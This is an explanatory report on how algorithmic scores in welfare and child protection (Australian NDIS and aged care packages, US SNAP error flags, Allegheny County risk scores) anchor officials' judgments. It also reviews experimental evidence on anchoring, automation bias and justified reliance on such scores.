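# How algorithmic scores anchor human decisions about welfare, and whether appeals undo it

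## Scores in welfare decisions and the ways they can steer an official

Welfare agencies in many countries compute a score for a person before an official decides what that person will get. A score here means any computed output about a person or family that reaches an official, whether it is a number, a category, a warning flag, an amount of money, or just "eligible" or "not eligible". The official is whoever in the agency makes or signs the decision, often a caseworker who deals directly with claimants or families. A claimant who disagrees with the outcome can usually ask the same agency for a second look, called a reconsideration, and can often appeal to a tribunal after that. The two main questions are how far the score moves the official's judgment and whether anyone later looks at the person's situation afresh.

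The computation behind a score can be simple. *Rethinking the Loop*, a guide to human oversight of benefits technology (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025), groups points-based questionnaires and data matching with machine learning because their risks overlap. Programmers can translate a rule into code wrongly, the recorded facts can be wrong or incomplete, and staff can lose the discretion to judge an individual case.

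Australia's National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for disabled people, uses an algorithm to compute a "typical support package", according to iTnews' *Automated NDIS assessments to stay but with "human element"* (2023). The algorithm bases the package on a participant's age, disability and level of function, and on the average requirements of people in the same categories. Staff can modify the package if it does not meet the person's specific needs, and a delegate, an official of the agency that runs the scheme, must sign off the plan.

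In a hypothetical case, the algorithm calculates a package of A$60,000 a year for a 34-year-old participant with multiple sclerosis. Her occupational therapist has written in a letter on her file that the partner who used to help her at night has moved out, and that she has fallen twice since. The delegate has perhaps half an hour to consider the figure and the letter.

### Three kinds of output

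An eligibility result is a yes or a no. In the United States, contractors such as Deloitte, Accenture and Optum design and run state systems that assess whether people qualify for Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, or for food aid under the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP). CBS News' *States pay Deloitte, others millions to comply with Trump law* recounts these systems' history of errors, which can cut off eligible people. Where a caseworker approves the result, she has little room for her own opinion because the law fixes the criteria. She can still question a recorded fact, questionnaire answer or matched record used in the computation.

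A welfare decision can depend heavily on one input. By 1 January 2027, states must require many adults on Medicaid to show 80 hours a month of work or similar activity, unless they are exempt, for instance because they are "medically frail". *States Rush To Figure Out How To Enforce Trump's Medicaid Work Requirements* (Cobb County Courier, 2026) reports, from a survey by the health research organisation KFF, that just over 30 states will check frailty using Medicaid claims data. A seriously ill person who has seen few doctors could fail that check. The caseworker's discretion then depends on whether she may accept other proof.

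An allocation score sets an amount, either hours of care or a budget. The NDIS package is one example, and the delegate may change it. Australia's Support at Home programme for older people also uses an allocation score, but its assessors may not change it. An assessor interviews the older person using a structured digital questionnaire, and an algorithm turns the answers into one of eight funding levels, from about A$10,700 to about A$78,100 a year, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*. An override is an official's decision that departs from the score or from the action attached to it. Support at Home assessors lost the power to make overrides on 1 November 2025, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*.

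A risk score predicts whether a payment contains an error or fraud, whether a jobseeker will still be out of work in a year, or whether a child will come to harm. Officials usually use it to decide where to direct attention, such as which files to check, whom to offer a training place or which families to visit. The score does not by itself determine entitlement, so officials formally have more discretion than they do with an eligibility result. In practice, their discretion depends on the consequences the agency attaches to a high score, which are substantial at some agencies.

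Child protection is relevant here even though families under investigation are not claiming a benefit. Its caseworkers also work from a file to a score to a decision, and researchers have run most of the field experiments in this area.

How much an official can do with an output depends on her role in the decision as well as on the kind of output. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban describe several roles for the human at the point of decision, and the examples fit them fairly well. The NDIS delegate reviews a finished output and keeps or changes it. A caseworker with a risk score uses it to help make her own decision. The aged care assessor supplies information, and the algorithm makes the determination. No official exercises judgment after that, so the score has no decision to steer at that stage. The assessor influences the result through how she records the answers, and any reconsideration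 of the person's case has to come from a review.

### Scores in use in 2026

Much of the current growth is in the United States, and a change in who pays for SNAP benefits explains a lot of it. Under the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, President Trump's tax and spending law, most states with a SNAP payment error rate of 6 percent or more will eventually have to pay 5, 10 or 15 percent of benefit costs, which the federal government used to cover in full. Newsweek reporter Suzanne Blake, in *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* (2026), gives a national error rate of 10.62 percent for fiscal year 2025 and cites a Brookings estimate that 35 states could owe a share based on that year's figures. Payment errors include underpayments as well as overpayments, and most are unintentional.

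Michigan has gone furthest in using such tools in daily casework. Its tool, MiCARA, combines AI with rules-based indicators to look for errors or inconsistencies before staff approve a SNAP case. The department's chief operating officer, David Knezek, told state senators in March 2026 that it had done 17,500 such reviews in three months. Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026) also reports his claim that the tool had caught more than $150,000 in potential payment errors in about 1,500 case reads. That is roughly $100 a case. These are the department's own figures, and Blake notes that officials have not disclosed how often MiCARA flags a case incorrectly.

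It is also not quite clear what a flag is supposed to mean. In a records request, the ACLU of Michigan (2026), a civil liberties group, cites reports that Knezek also spoke of targeting cases "most likely for fraud". Looking for fraud is different from catching a mistyped income, and a caseworker who reads a flag as a hint of fraud will probably treat the family differently.

Other states are buying systems rather than building their own. Nevada has spent about $1 million on a product from the software company SAS that assigns risk scores to potential errors so that workers can check the most likely ones first. SAS says the system helped caseworkers find $130,000 a month in overpayments during its first two months. The state says it has led to no wrongful denials or delays. West Virginia has paid nearly $900,000 for the same technology and expects full operation by early 2027, and Florida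 lawmakers have approved $4 million for machine learning. Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026) calls the systems states are buying untested, which seems fair while the main performance figures come from a vendor and the agencies themselves.

Some of the new software does not produce a score for an official. Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* also describes chatbots that answer Medicaid questions, and work in New Hampshire with Google's Gemini to simplify filing unemployment claims. Such tools can do harm, but they affect the claimant rather than the official's judgment.

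Officials in Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia all say that their systems assist caseworkers and do not replace them. Michigan has reason to insist on this because its earlier unemployment fraud system, MiDAS, wrongly accused about 40,000 people in its first two years. When the state later reviewed 22,000 of the fraud determinations, it found no fraud in 93 percent of them. The officials' assurance means that a caseworker signs the decision, but it doesn't show how often she decides that a flag is wrong, and the financial incentive does not favour her doing so. A finance commentator whom Blake quotes points out that the main error rate leaves out eligible people whom the state wrongly turns away. A caseworker therefore adds to the rate that costs the state money if she mistakenly clears a flagged case, but not if she wrongly denies it.

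In 2026, Australia is debating whether to restore human assessors' power to override the algorithm in its aged care assessment system. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who oversees federal administration, reported in October that the health department had run the system unreasonably, and he recommended changing the law to allow overrides, according to Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*. The inquiry did not test whether the algorithm's results are clinically sound, according to Social Mag's *Aide à domicile*. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that the government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027.

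### Anchoring

Suppose the NDIS delegate would have settled on A$90,000 if she had read the woman's file without seeing a number. With the A$60,000 package on the screen, she reads the same letter, honestly tries to estimate the cost of help at night, and arrives at A$70,000. Anchoring would look like this. A first number pulls a later judgment towards it by more than the information in that number justifies.

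The classic account of anchoring is *Judgment under Uncertainty*, by the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1974). They spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants to get a number between 0 and 100, then asked about a percentage, such as the share of African countries in the United Nations. Participants said whether the true figure was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, then moved up or down from that number to their own estimate. The median estimate was 25 in the group that started from 10 and 45 in the group that started from 65, even though the wheel plainly held no information about the United Nations. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

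Tversky and Kahneman attribute anchoring to insufficient adjustment, meaning that people start from an initial value, move in the right direction and stop too soon. Their multiplication experiment shows the same effect when people produce the anchor themselves. High school students had five seconds to estimate a product. Those who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 gave a median estimate of 2,250, while those who saw the same numbers in ascending order gave 512. The correct answer is 40,320. The students had time for only the first few steps, and they anchored on the partial result, which is larger in the descending order.

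Psychologists later proposed another mechanism, selective recall. When people consider whether a number is about right, they tend to recall evidence that fits it. The delegate who wonders whether A$60,000 is enough may think first of what the woman still does for herself and the equipment she already has. The delegate may think of the woman's falls at night later, or give them less weight, even though the file has not changed.

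The two accounts can both be true, but they suggest different remedies. If officials stop adjusting too soon, more time and effort should move them further from the number. If the number shapes which facts they think of, extra time may just produce more facts that fit it, and it would be better to tell officials to look for reasons why the number is wrong. Payments did not shrink the effect, which is hard to explain if anchoring is simply laziness.

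The wheel experiment shows that an uninformative number can move a judgment. But the participants were guessing at facts they mostly did not know, with no file and no training in the subject, so the experiment cannot show how far an informative number moves a benefits official who has the therapist's letter in front of her.

### Other ways to follow a score, or to ignore it

The delegate could sign for A$60,000 without any anchoring. She may be convinced that the woman needs A$90,000, but changing the package requires a written justification and a supervisor's approval, and she has eleven more plans to finish by Friday. This is a default effect, in which a preset outcome stands because departing from it takes effort, permission or justification. The score has changed her decision but not her opinion. A shorter form might fix a default effect, but it would not help if the delegate already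 believed the woman needed A$70,000.

Automation bias is a failure to act on evidence that the system has got something wrong. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban quote the researchers Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, who define it as "overreliance on algorithmic advice even in the face of 'warning signals' from other sources". Suppose the record behind the package still lists the partner as a live-in carer, but the letter says he has gone. The delegate shows automation bias if she reads the letter and signs for A$60,000 anyway, assuming the system had allowed for his absence. She also shows it if she never opens the letter because nothing on the screen marked the file as unusual. An anchored delegate, by contrast, may read everything, spot the outdated record and raise the budget, but by too little. Anchoring also doesn't require faith in computers, since even a number from a wheel of fortune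 can anchor people.

Some officials instead show algorithm aversion, which means giving a system's output less weight than its accuracy deserves. The delegate, for example, might have ignored the algorithm's packages ever since seeing it make an absurd recommendation last month. This may look like independence, and it might even produce the right budget for this woman. Over many plans, however, it discards useful information, and participants with similar needs get budgets that depend on their delegate's opinion.

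Justified reliance is hard to distinguish from anchoring because the two can look the same from outside. The delegate who would have written A$90,000 alone wrote A$70,000 with the package in view. Her A$90,000 may have been little more than a guess, since she has handled few cases of multiple sclerosis, while the package may reflect the plans of several hundred people with the same condition, many of whom live alone. If so, a careful person in her position should move towards the package, and A$70,000 may be the right amount. The figures on the form would be the same whether she was anchored or had good reason to rely on the package. To tell the difference, a researcher would have to know what she would have decided without the score, and how well such packages match what people like the woman in this case turn out to need.

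## Telling anchoring apart from justified use of a score

An official who approves the amount an algorithm calculated may not have been influenced by the score. She and the algorithm often work from the same facts, so she could have reached the same amount from the file alone. In *'Just like I thought'*, an experiment with Dutch police officers and a mock predictive policing system, the officers followed AI recommendations that matched their own professional judgment. Counting only how often they agreed with the system would have overestimated its influence.

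The score may also have given her good reason to change her mind, as the NDIS package may have given the delegate, so a change of mind doesn't prove anchoring either. The test is whether she moved further than the score's accuracy justified.

### How far the official moved

Take an official who reads a man's file and estimates that he needs 10 hours of home care a week. She then sees a score of 20 hours and awards 14. Her weight of advice is the share of the distance between her first estimate and the score that her final estimate covers:

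weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (score − first estimate) = (14 − 10) ÷ (20 − 10) = 0.4

A weight of advice of 0 means that a person ignored the score, 0.5 that she moved halfway from her first estimate to the score, and 1 that she adopted it. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), which used this measure to compare how people respond to different predictive models, explains that a final answer near the model's doesn't show how far the person moved, because she may have started there. The weight of advice is high if she moved a long way toward the model's answer and low if she started near it and stayed there.

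If the NDIS delegate had written down A$90,000 before she saw the A$60,000 package, and then settled on A$70,000, her weight of advice would be two-thirds. In ordinary casework nobody asks her to write down her first figure, so it isn't in her file.

The measure is unreliable when the first estimate is close to the score. An official who starts at 19 hours, sees a score of 20 and ends at 21 has a weight of 2. For one who starts at 20, the weight is undefined because the formula divides by zero. Averages can also hide differences that affect a claimant's chances. A mean weight of 0.4 could come from an office where every official moves 40 percent of the way to the score, or from one where four in ten officials adopt every score and the rest ignore them.

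Whether 0.4 is too much depends on how good the score is and how good the official is.

### How far she should have moved

Suppose the official's own estimates are typically off by about 3 hours and the score is typically off by about 6. Squaring those gives error variances of 9 and 36. If the two sets of errors are independent, and neither source runs consistently high or low, the best combination weights each source by its precision, which is 1 divided by its error variance. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, use this rule to model how a person combines her own belief with a recommendation. The weight on the score comes out as:

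official's error variance ÷ (official's error variance + score's error variance) = 9 ÷ (9 + 36) = 0.2

The official should therefore have gone from 10 hours to 12. She went to 14, twice as far as the evidence justified. With a weight of *w* on the score, the combined estimate has an error variance of 36*w*² + 9(1 − *w*)². At the proper weight of 0.2, the variance is 7.2, lower than the 9 for her own estimate. At 0.4, the weight she used, it is 9 again, so doubling the proper weight cancelled all the accuracy she could have gained from the score. If she had adopted the score outright, a weight of 1, the variance would have been 36.

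If the variances were swapped, the right weight on the score would be 0.8. The official who awards 14 hours would then be giving a good score too little weight, which is algorithm aversion, but her form would look the same.

Independent errors are a strong assumption in a welfare office, because the official and the algorithm often read the same record. If the record wrongly lists a live-in carer, both will tend to estimate too low. If the two variances stay the same but the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the best weight on the score falls to zero. The score then adds nothing to what the official already knows, and its agreement with her estimate mostly reflects their shared mistake.

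An official can also follow the rule perfectly and still give the score too much weight, because Liu and Sinchaisri's equations use her beliefs about the accuracy of her sources, and those beliefs may be wrong. If our official believed that the score's error variance was 13.5, the formula would give a weight of exactly 0.4. She would be relying on the score too much because she had misjudged its quality. Better information about the score's track record could correct that mistake, but it would not remove anchoring.

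The harder problem is that computing an error variance requires knowing the true answer. For eligibility, the rules determine the correct result. A risk score can be compared with a later event, although the agency's intervention may have changed that event. No later event reveals the right number of care hours, so a researcher would have to rely on a panel of experienced assessors, who may disagree. The benchmark is therefore least certain for allocation scores, such as care hours, which are the outputs that look most like an anchor.

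### Scores that carry no information

A researcher can get round part of this problem with numbers that have nothing to do with the case. Suppose one group of officials sees a random score of 10 hours on a set of files and another group sees a random score of 20 on the same files. The first group awards 13 hours on average and the second 17. The anchoring index divides the difference between the awards by the difference between the scores:

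anchoring index = (17 − 13) ÷ (20 − 10) = 0.4

Officials do not have to record a first estimate. The figures are what one would expect if they would have awarded 15 hours without a score and each gave the displayed score a weight of 0.4.

If the officials know that the number is random, its proper weight is zero, and the whole 0.4 is bias. Tversky and Kahneman's wheel of fortune meets that condition. Its two numbers were 55 points apart and the median estimates 20 points apart, an index of about 0.36. Professionals are also swayed by numbers that should carry no weight. In 2006, the psychologists Englich, Mussweiler and Strack had legal professionals throw a pair of rigged dice before choosing a prison sentence in a hypothetical shoplifting case. Those who rolled a low number gave five months on average, and those who rolled a high number gave eight.

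The anchoring index is much weaker evidence of bias when officials think the score comes from a working algorithm, because they have a reason to use it. An index of 0.4 then measures their reliance on the score, some or all of which may be justified. In a 1987 experiment by Northcraft and Neale, real estate agents valued a house after reading a booklet with a high or low asking price. Their index was 0.41, compared with 0.48 for business students. But agents can normally learn something about a house from its asking price, so part of that 0.41 may be good practice.

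### Altering the score

Researchers outside the laboratory have no random scores to study, so they have to separate a score's anchoring effect from the effect of the information in it. They can alter the score, show it only to some people, take advantage of an accidental error, or change when people see it.

Vaccaro and Waldo altered scores from COMPAS, software that many US courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. They asked online workers to rate the risk of 40 real defendants from Broward County, Florida, based on short profiles. One group saw COMPAS scores that had been lowered by three points, and the other saw scores that had been raised by three, within the limits of a ten-point scale. The average rating was 3.88 in the low-score group and 5.96 in the high-score group.

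Vaccaro and Waldo calculate an average anchoring index of 0.57, which seems high given that the group averages are only 2.08 points apart. In the middle of the scale, the two versions of a score differed by six points, which would imply an index of about 0.35. The ratio rises only for defendants near the ends of the scale, where there was less room to alter the score. The direction of the effect is clear, but I would not rely on its size.

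The two researchers describe the effect as a cognitive bias, but their design can't establish that. Participants believed the scores came from real software, and nothing warned them that the scores had been altered. COMPAS was right about 65.0 percent of the time, compared with 54.2 percent for participants who worked without it, so a sensible participant would have given the score considerable weight. The experiment does show that the score influenced judgments, since the same profile with a different number produced a different judgment. To test for bias, a researcher could add a fact to some files that the score plainly misses, such as a carer having moved out, and check whether people give the score less weight in those files.

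Altered scores rarely suit live casework, because the agency would have to give its officials false information about real people.

### Showing the score to some people only

An agency can more easily defend withholding the score from a random group of officials than showing them a false one. But comparing their decisions with those of officials who saw the score measures the combined effect of the score's useful information and its undue influence. A difference between the groups is therefore not evidence of bias unless the researcher can also tell whether the score made the decisions better or worse.

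Vaccaro and Waldo also ran this comparison, with 225 online workers in three groups of 75. Participants who saw the genuine COMPAS scores predicted reoffending correctly 51.0 percent of the time, no better than the 54.2 percent for those who saw no scores. This is hard to reconcile with the other experiment, because people who give real weight to a score that is more accurate than they are should improve. Perhaps the scores shifted participants' risk ratings but didn't often change their yes-or-no predictions, or perhaps participants followed the scores in the wrong cases.

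Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, displayed scores at random to look for a different effect. A score is meant to change an official's estimate of a risk, but it may also change how much weight she gives that risk relative to everything else she is supposed to consider. Comparing decisions made with and without the score mixes the two effects.

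Green and Chen had some people estimate risk and others make decisions, because asking the decision-makers about risk would itself have made them think about it. Of the 2,140 lay participants they analysed, 1,040 dealt with criminal defendants awaiting trial and 1,100 with applications for government home improvement loans. Within each setting, some participants saw a risk score and others did not. A quarter of participants estimated risk, and the rest decided whether to release or detain a defendant, or whether to approve or reject a loan. Green and Chen then used the average estimate for each defendant or applicant, with or without the score, as a stand-in for the risk that the decision-makers perceived.

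The loan results are more relevant to welfare, since the loans were meant to help low-income applicants whom banks turn away. The score made participants' estimates of default risk more accurate and much lower, reducing the average from 38.5 to 24.3 percent. This should have reduced rejections too, but the rejection rate stayed about the same, at 22.1 percent without the score and 23.1 percent with it. At any given level of perceived risk, participants who saw the score were more reluctant to lend, and the odds of rejection were 2.09 times as high. An applicant with a perceived risk of 30 percent had an 8.7 percent chance of rejection without the score and an 18.8 percent chance with it.

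In simulations, Green and Chen estimated that the rejection rate would have dropped from 22.2 to 14.9 percent if the score had changed only the risk estimates. With the change in attitude included, the rate was 23.2 percent.

Participants who judged defendants became more sensitive to differences in risk when they saw the score. Each extra 10 percentage points of perceived risk multiplied the odds of detention by 2.39 with the score, compared with 1.82 without it. This made detention less likely for a defendant with a perceived risk of 30 percent and more likely for one at 60 percent. It also widened the simulated gap in detention rates between Black and white defendants from 5.6 to 7.5 percentage points. Participants did not seem to notice the change. Those who had seen a score expressed less support for basing decisions on risk than those who had not.

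Neither the weight of advice nor the anchoring index would have detected this effect. Participants made their risk estimates more accurate by moving them towards the score, as they should under the precision benchmark, but then turned down people they would otherwise have helped. An official who reads a fraud score could likewise estimate the chance of fraud more accurately and still give too little thought to a family's need for food. However, the analysis used other participants' perceived risks in place of those of the people making the decisions, and Green and Chen could not explain why the effect took a different form in the two settings.

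### Caseworkers and a chatbot of varying quality

The most direct evidence from people who work with benefits comes from *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026), a study of 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles. They help people apply for SNAP and other programmes but do not decide claims, and had about four years of experience on average. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about California's SNAP rules. A control group of 31 worked alone, while the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside every question.

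The researchers set the chatbot's suggestions in advance, choosing which would be right and which wrong, so that its accuracy ranged from 53 to 100 percent depending on the group. The design combines random display with altered advice, and two experts had checked the answer to every question. The researchers could therefore test whether following the advice was a mistake, which was not possible in the COMPAS experiment.

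Caseworkers without suggestions got 49 percent of the questions right. A poor chatbot (53 to 73 percent accurate) raised that by 8 percentage points, and a very good one (at least 96 percent accurate) raised it by 27. On the 35 questions for which the researchers had a plausible wrong suggestion, caseworkers alone scored 38 percent. A correct suggestion raised that to 73 percent, and an incorrect one lowered it by 18 percentage points. Wrong suggestions did the most harm on easy questions, where caseworkers who saw them were about two-thirds less accurate than the control group.

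The caseworkers also left a lot of the chatbot's good advice unused, though these figures might suggest that they relied on it too much. On hard questions, the control group scored 22 percent, and caseworkers with a chatbot that was always correct scored only 65 percent, although they could have scored 100 by copying its answers. Gosciak and colleagues consider this underuse the larger problem if chatbots keep improving.

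An average weight of advice would hide both errors, accepting bad suggestions and rejecting good ones, because they partly cancel out. Caseworkers struggled to tell the chatbot's good suggestions from its bad ones. Their impressions of its accuracy had a correlation of only 0.04 with its actual accuracy, and they agreed with it about as often when its accuracy was poor as when it was excellent. Making them more sceptical or more trusting would have reduced one kind of error and increased the other.

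About 37 percent of the participants failed an attention check, but excluding them did not change the direction of the results. The chatbot gave an answer and a rationale rather than a number, so the experiment is more about reliance and automation bias than anchoring in the strict sense.

### Accidents and the order of viewing

Software faults sometimes show officials wrong scores in real cases, which no ethics board would approve as an experiment. If the fault affected cases more or less at random, and the agency later worked out the correct scores, a researcher can compare how officials treated similar families whose displayed scores differed. A fault of this kind in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, produced some of the best field evidence on child protection workers. However, researchers cannot choose the size of the errors, and they have to show that officials did not notice the fault.

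In the remaining design, which psychologists call a judge–advisor experiment, participants record a decision, receive advice, and then decide again. The first decision provides the initial estimate needed to calculate the weight of advice. Liu and Sinchaisri used this design in an online game in which 69 participants forecast figures for a city's services. When two AI systems offered advice, participants gave their own first forecast about a third of the weight in their final one.

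When a decision is yes or no, researchers can't measure how far people move toward the advice, so they count how often people switch. In *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024), participants saw the model's advice only when it differed from their first decision. In a trial run with ten students, nobody had changed an answer after seeing advice that agreed with it. This design is efficient, but participants soon learn that any advice they see is a disagreement, whereas officials also see scores that agree with their judgment.

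Researchers can separate anchoring from justified reliance on a score by comparing officials who see the score before reading the file with officials who see it afterwards. A rational official should reach the same award either way, because she has the same information. If officials who see a score of 20 first award 16 hours on average, and those who see it last award 14, the information in the score cannot explain the 2-hour difference. The comparison does not show which group was closer to the right answer. Officials who see the score last may cling to a figure they have already written down, much as Tversky and Kahneman's students stayed close to the product of their first few multiplications.

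### Advice that people follow selectively

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) tested whether people defer more to algorithms than to human advisers. Participants in their Dutch experiments saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. Some learned that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others that a human expert had. Participants deferred no more to the algorithm than to the expert, but this result doesn't show whether they gave too much weight to both.

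The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, again with no significant difference between the algorithm and the expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence. An ordinary measure of influence could miss it, because people might follow the advice at a reasonable rate overall but too often when it concerned one group.

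The researchers then repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants and did not find selective adherence. They suggest that the recent childcare benefits scandal, in which the Dutch tax authority's use of an algorithm had discriminatory results, had made civil servants more alert to the danger. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. As before, participants showed no extra deference to the algorithm.

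### Is it just ordinary deference?

Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, argues that researchers often use the word "anchoring" for reasonable behaviour. He criticises two 2022 experiments in which Rastogi and colleagues asked online workers to predict whether students would pass a class. The researchers told the workers that an AI model was 85 percent accurate and picked practice examples that matched this figure. In the first experiment's main task, they reversed some of the model's predictions, lowering its accuracy to 58 percent. They counted workers who followed the wrong predictions as anchored.

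Collins replies that the workers had used the information they were given. A simple calculation supports him. Suppose a worker is right 60 percent of the time on her own, her errors are independent of the model's, and the two disagree. If the model is 85 percent accurate, the chance that it is right is (0.85 × 0.4) ÷ (0.85 × 0.4 + 0.15 × 0.6), or about 79 percent, so she should follow it. At the model's true accuracy of 58 percent, the chance falls to about 48 percent, but she had no way of knowing that.

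He also notes that a worker could avoid all harm from the model's errors only by ignoring it completely, and would then lose the benefit of its correct advice. In the second experiment, each condition that made workers less likely to follow wrong advice also made them less likely to follow correct advice. A simple disagreement rate also doesn't show whether a worker starts from the model's answer and adjusts it, or defers to it until she sees a clear reason not to.

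The objection is strong for the altered COMPAS scores, because participants had no reason to doubt them. It partly covers the SNAP caseworkers, since following a chatbot of unknown quality is reasonable for someone who gets half the questions wrong. It is weaker where they gave up the answer to an easy question that most of them would have got right alone. It does not explain Green and Chen's results, because deference to a score might change a participant's estimate of an applicant's risk but gives her no reason to reject more applicants at the same perceived risk. Selective adherence is also hard to justify as deference, unless the advice was more reliable for minority teachers. The objection does not apply to the dice and the wheel, which carried no information.

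Collins goes further and says that anchors are usually too weak, because people adjust too far from models that outperform them. He cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies, which found that humans and AI together usually did worse than the better of the two alone. He is probably right about many prediction tasks, but his claim is harder to extend to decisions about care packages. The official may have a letter that the algorithm never processed, and nobody has established how accurate the score is. If she defers to the score because she assumes a government system must be about right, she has no accuracy figure to support that assumption.

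The woman with multiple sclerosis is short of the same A$20,000 in either case, but the remedy differs. If the NDIS delegate gave the package too much weight because she thought it more accurate than it is, the agency should publish the package's error rates for people in similar situations. If the number changed how she read the therapist's letter, error rates may not help much.

### What lay participants and short case descriptions leave out

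Most of these experiments used online workers, and it may not be possible to predict from them whether officials would do better or worse. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared 1,592 members of the American public with cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. The public followed incorrect AI advice in 9.0 percent of trials and the cadets in 3.9 percent. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. Training seems to have helped the cadets, or perhaps people who become cadets were different to begin with. Green and Chen, however, cite research in which financial professionals showed some of the same biases as lay people to a greater degree. They caution that their own results do not reflect experts making real decisions.

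A short case description, or vignette, also puts every relevant fact in one paragraph, so the official doesn't have to search for it. In a real case, the delegate has to find the letter in the file before she can weigh it, and she may never look for it because the score seems normal. Experiments that test only whether people follow bad advice cannot detect this failure to look, and *What is Human in Judgment?* acknowledges this limitation in its own design.

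Participants in vignette studies seldom have to get a supervisor's approval, write a justification or finish other plans by a deadline, so these studies provide little evidence about default effects. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants checked AI suggestions in a labelling task and corrected fewer of the wrong ones when a correction took a little extra effort. The same report concludes that the strength of automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

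The experiments are also too short to show how people treat a score after long experience with it. Green and Chen's participants finished in about 19 minutes. A caseworker may see the same system's scores for years, learn which ones her manager will question, and hear about the system's mistakes from colleagues. She might come to trust the scores more than any participant did, or stop looking at them.

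## What child protection workers do when they are shown a risk score

A few child protection agencies in the United States have let researchers follow what their workers do with a risk score on real cases, in some counties for years. The findings differ widely. Workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, investigated about two-thirds of the families that the software labelled as mandatory investigations, and more than half of those it had labelled that way by mistake. Teams in Douglas County, Colorado, tended to look at the score, explain to each other why it was wrong, and keep the decision they had already made.

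### The decision and the 1–20 score

When somebody, often a teacher, doctor or police officer, reports a concern about a child to a hotline, the agency decides whether to send an investigator to the family. American agencies handle about four million such calls a year (Grimon and Mills, 2025, *Better Together?*), and workers have only minutes for each decision. An unnecessary investigation can frighten and stigmatise a family, but failing to investigate can leave a child with someone who is hurting them.

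The score is a whole number from 1 to 20. Software computes it from government records, mainly the family's past contact with child protection, to predict how likely the child is to end up in foster care. The developers rank children by predicted risk and divide them into 20 equal groups, so the score shows a child's rank, not a probability. In the Colorado county that Grimon and Mills studied, the predicted chance of removal from home within two years was below 0.5 percent for a score of 1, 14 percent for a 15 and 48 percent for a 20. About six in seven children with a 15 would therefore stay at home, although a 15 sounds alarming on a scale that stops at 20. The screen also showed the percentage, but workers there talked only about the 1–20 number, as did the teams in Douglas County.

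The Colorado models don't use any information from the new report. A child with no history can get a low score even when the caller describes clear sexual abuse, which state law requires the agency to investigate. The score can also be very high for a complaint that falls short of the legal definition of neglect, if the child's family has a long history. Workers therefore have good reasons to depart from the score, and doing so often isn't in itself a sign of algorithm aversion.

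Ignoring the score would also be a mistake. *Using maltreatment to predict hospitalization for injury rate*, in Contemporary Pediatrics, reports on a 2020 study of one such model. The rate of abuse-related injuries was 2.0 per 1,000 among children the model scored as high-risk and 0.2 per 1,000 among those it scored as low-risk.

### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. A call worker hears the report, can look up the family in the county's records, enters the details and then receives one score. This is the highest score any child in the case gets from two models, one that predicts removal from home and one that predicts another report to the hotline. In the years that researchers have studied, the software labelled a case a "mandatory screen-in" when a child's removal score was 18 or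 more. The worker could still decide against an investigation, but only with a supervisor's approval.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the risk scores that child protection workers saw with the scores that correct inputs would have produced. Until February 2019, a fault made some database queries return zero for families that did have a history, and the software computed scores from those zeros without the workers knowing. The comparison covered 11,802 reports, excluding cases in which workers had no choice. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right.

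The tool clearly had some influence on which families workers investigated. Among cases whose correct removal score was 18 or more, the share they investigated rose from 58 percent before the tool was introduced to 71 percent afterwards. The county still investigated about 45 percent of all reports, probably because it lacked the staff to investigate more.

Workers investigated 66 percent of all cases shown with the mandatory label, and 57 percent of those shown with it in error. The first figure includes the mislabelled cases, so the difference between correct and incorrect labels must be more than nine points. Workers evidently recognised some of the false labels, but they still investigated more than half of the mislabelled families. Some of those families probably had real scores just under the threshold and might have been investigated anyway.

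Workers were much better at catching scores that were too low than scores that were too high. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated about 30 percent when the score was correct or too high, and almost 60 percent when it was too low. They investigated overestimated cases less often than correctly scored ones only at the top of the scale. They investigated families who should have had the mandatory label at about the same rate whatever score was displayed, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low. This is hard to reconcile with anchoring, which should have reduced investigations when the displayed score was far too low.

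Later decisions about the families suggest that the workers were right to worry. After a visit, a social worker decides whether to open a case and provide services. Among investigated families in the same 11-to-15 range, social workers did so for more than half of those whose scores were too low and for 15 percent of the rest.

One weakness of the comparison is that De-Arteaga and colleagues computed the correct scores afterwards, and a family's record can change in the meantime, for example when the agency identifies a different adult as the person responsible. If investigations prompted some of those changes, they may have raised a few families' recomputed scores. The researchers think such changes affected the scores much less than the false zeros did.

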